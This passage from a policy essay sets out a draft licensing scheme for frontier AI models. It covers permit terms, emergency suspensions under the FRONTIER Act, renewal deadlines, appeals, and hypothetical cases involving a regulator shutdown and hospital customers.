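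| Rasser | After 30 days | A written determination, with independent validation |

Under any of the last three proposals, the Commerce Department would have had to justify keeping its June 2026 order in force.

A tight deadline can also end a dangerous model's suspension by accident. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. A missed deadline would be hard to fix, because the FRONTIER Act allows a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and a second provisional order only on materially different facts. The Secretary could prove the danger at the hearing, miss the deadline by a day, and have no power to suspend the model again for the same fault. A better rule would allow a second suspension on the same facts if a court approved it.

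An expiring suspension may also tempt a developer to wait instead of fixing the fault. The developer could dispute the tests, answer questions slowly and hope that officials move on. A suspended model earns nothing, but a rich company might accept that for 45 days to avoid weakening its best product. This tactic could work under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer whose suspension lapses is as free as it was before the suspension.

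Waiting is much less attractive to the developer if the suspended model's permit has an end date that the suspension doesn't extend. The two FRONTIER orders last 135 days in total. If they applied to a six-month permit, and the suspension was equally likely to start on any day of the term, the permit would expire before the orders did in about three out of four cases. The developer would then have to prove that the model was safe to get the permit back.

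### A draft permit

The following permit is for a large model that customers use over the internet.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model, identified by the fingerprint of its weights, on the servers of named cloud providers. Each provider needs a signed statement from the regulator less than seven days old. |
| Term | Three months at first, then six months at a time. |
| Renewal | The holder applies six weeks before the end date and must show that it meets the conditions. |
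| Late decision | One extension of 30 days, with no new customers or versions. Days when the regulator is closed don't count, but the extension can't exceed 60 days in all. A suspended model gets no extension. |
| Suspension | It starts at once and lapses after 30 days unless the regulator confirms it in writing. It then lasts up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The permit's end date doesn't move. |
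| Refusal | Three reviewers who did not approve the model last time decide, and publish their reasons. |
| Appeal | The holder can go to court, and so can anyone who submitted safety evidence. The decision stands during the appeal. |
| Essential customers | The holder keeps an older approved model ready for hospitals and similar users, and practises the switch every term. |

The regulator's computer signs the weekly statements automatically until an official stops it or the permit ends. If the developer owns the data centres, the regulator needs either its own monitor there or chips that require a licence to run.

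If a full review costs $1.25 million, six months is roughly the cheapest term on the invented figures for risk and harm used earlier. The first term is shorter because outsiders find many faults soon after release. The regulator must also be able to afford the reviews. With 60 permitted models on six-month terms, it would have 120 renewals a year. If each cost the regulator only $125,000, a tenth of the price of a full review, the total would be $15 million. According to Sexton, that is the entire budget of CAISI, the existing federal testing office. The FRONTIER Act may not solve this problem, judging by the title of one critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

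ARI's distinction between compliance and adequacy is useful for deciding what evidence to require at renewal. Compliance means the developer follows its published safety plan, which an outside auditor can check. Adequacy means the plan is good enough, and ARI would never let the government delegate that judgement. According to Policy Gradients, a Foundation for American Innovation publication, the FRONTIER Act requires a review of adequacy only for the very largest developers. The draft permit requires both compliance and adequacy for every model.

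Software checks the plain facts, such as the fingerprint, the fees and the results of the named tests. If any check fails, the renewal stops until the holder fixes the problem. If every check passes, the reviewers decide whether to grant the renewal. They must state in writing whether the tests still cover the known dangers and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also respond to every serious outside finding since the last renewal, up to the day they decide.

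The holder bears the burden of proof at renewal, and the regulator bears it during the term. This gives the developer and its customers some security for six months at a time, while letting the regulator end the permit on its expiry date without proving a danger. In the US, the law creating the permit would have to exclude section 558(c) expressly. Otherwise, the permit would stay in force past that date if the regulator was late in deciding on renewal.

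No minister can overrule the three reviewers. ControlAI's US proposal suggests commissioners with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties, which would make it harder for one president to replace them all. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to any such gatekeeper because it expects the industry to capture it or politicians to use it against companies they dislike. Cato still considers the present informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, which would at least require public reasons and allow appeals. The draft includes both safeguards, but neither would fully protect a developer from hostile reviewers who could write a plausible refusal.

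Letting outsiders appeal is meant to correct the imbalance in the DigiCert case, where the court heard only from the company that wanted to keep its certificates. A competitor could misuse this right, but its appeal would not take the model offline. When a developer appeals against a refusal, however, even a sound model would stay offline until the developer won, so courts would have to move quickly. The FRONTIER Act gives the judge ten days to set a timetable.

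### A fault found two weeks after renewal

Suppose the regulator renews the permit on 1 July to run until 31 December, and on 15 July outside testers report the same water-utility fault as in the invented case. The regulator has just reviewed the model, so it already has test results for comparison. Rasser argues that this makes a 72-hour emergency review feasible, since its staff need to check only one claim.

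On 18 July the regulator confirms the claim and suspends the model. Providers that receive the order stop that day, and any that don't must stop by 25 July, when their last signed statement expires. People who depend on the water utility are therefore at risk for three days if the order arrives and for at most ten if it doesn't.

The suspension lapses on 17 August unless the regulator confirms it. If the 72-hour review was wrong and nobody corrects it, the developer and its customers lose the model for 30 days. If the danger is real and the regulator confirms the suspension, it can continue until 15 November or, with a new finding, until the permit ends on 31 December.

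Suppose instead that the regulator is too timid to suspend anything. The model stays on for 169 days after the report, and the public bears the risk throughout. On 31 December the reviewers must answer the testers' finding in writing before they can renew the permit. The end date limits the damage from the regulator's timidity, but it still leaves a serious fault in place for a long time.

### A regulator closed for a month

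Now suppose the developer applies for renewal on time, in November, but a budget dispute closes the regulator from 15 December to 13 January, and the permit's end date passes with no decision. The extension begins on 1 January, but its 30 days count only from 14 January, when the staff return, so they have until 12 February to decide. Hospitals, banks and law firms that already use the model can continue without interruption. The developer can't take new customers for six weeks, and if the model is dangerous, the public is exposed for 43 extra days.

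If end dates are evenly spread, about ten of the 60 permits will expire during the closure, and the regulator will have to decide on those ten as well as the next month's ten. Without the rule on closed days, a permit that ended on 15 December would lose its extension on the day the staff returned.

The closure causes two worse problems. If the computer that signs the weekly statements also shuts down, all 60 models stop within about a week, including the sound ones. And if the regulator suspended a dangerous model on 10 December, the suspension lapses on 9 January because nobody is at work to confirm it. The draft therefore also needs to require that a small emergency staff stay at work to run the computer, and to let them ask a court to extend a suspension.

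Somebody has to pay the emergency staff during a budget dispute. ControlAI suggests funding the regulator from industry fees, which would continue during the dispute. Rasser prefers public money, so that the regulator does not depend on the companies it supervises. A reserve of public money large enough to pay them for two months would meet both concerns.

### A holder with hospitals among its customers

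Suppose the model suspended on 18 July also sorts referral letters and drafts discharge notes for 200 hospitals. If it simply stopped, urgent referrals could wait while staff went back to reading them by hand. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving such users to a backup or an earlier version, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to particular users or uses.

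Under the draft permit, the hospitals move to the older model on 18 July. Its drafts are worse, but letters still go out. The regulator must first check that the older model doesn't have the same fault. This is quite possible, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. The older model also needs a permit with a different end date, or both could expire together. A smaller copy of the suspended model would be a poor backup under the FRONTIER Act, because an order covers models made by modifying the original's weights unless the order provides otherwise.

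If the older model fails or has the same fault, the regulator could let the hospitals' accounts use the suspended model for 14 more days, until 1 August, while everyone else stayed cut off. A thief with a hospital's login could still get help with an attack, but there would be far fewer accounts to watch. After 1 August the hospitals would have to manage without the model, and patients would suffer if staff couldn't keep up.

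The exception needs strict limits because it gives developers a reason to sign up hospitals as customers for protection. The regulator should approve the list of essential customers at each renewal, rather than invite requests during an emergency, as DigiCert did.

### Signs that the permit has stopped working

A long period without refusals is the first warning sign. If one in 50 renewals should fail and the regulator decides 120 a year, the chance that none deserves refusal is about 9% in one year and under 1% over two. After two years without a refusal, the regulator is therefore probably renewing models that it should have stopped. Alternatively, developers may be fixing faults or withdrawing weak applications before the decision, as several drug companies did. The regulator should publish those cases too. If it has no refusals, withdrawals or tightened conditions to report, its reviews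 have become a formality.

Extensions should be rare and granted one permit at a time. The draft allows only one extension per renewal, so a regulator that wants to extend 20 permits a second time will need a new rule or law. Once it gets one, developers will expect another and have less reason to apply for renewal on time. An early sign of trouble is a rising share of permits in their extension period while the regulator is open, because it means the staff can't review renewals as often as the term they chose requires.

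An unused suspension power is harder to judge, because there may have been no emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress on emergency orders at least twice a year, but a report with no orders in it wouldn't show whether an order would work. The regulator could find out by holding a rehearsal once a term. It could withdraw permission from a harmless test model that every cloud provider runs, and record how many providers stop it and how quickly. The developer could also move a few hospitals, with their agreement, to the older model for an afternoon to see whether they can still do their work. The regulator would then learn about any problems before it has to suspend a model that people depend on.
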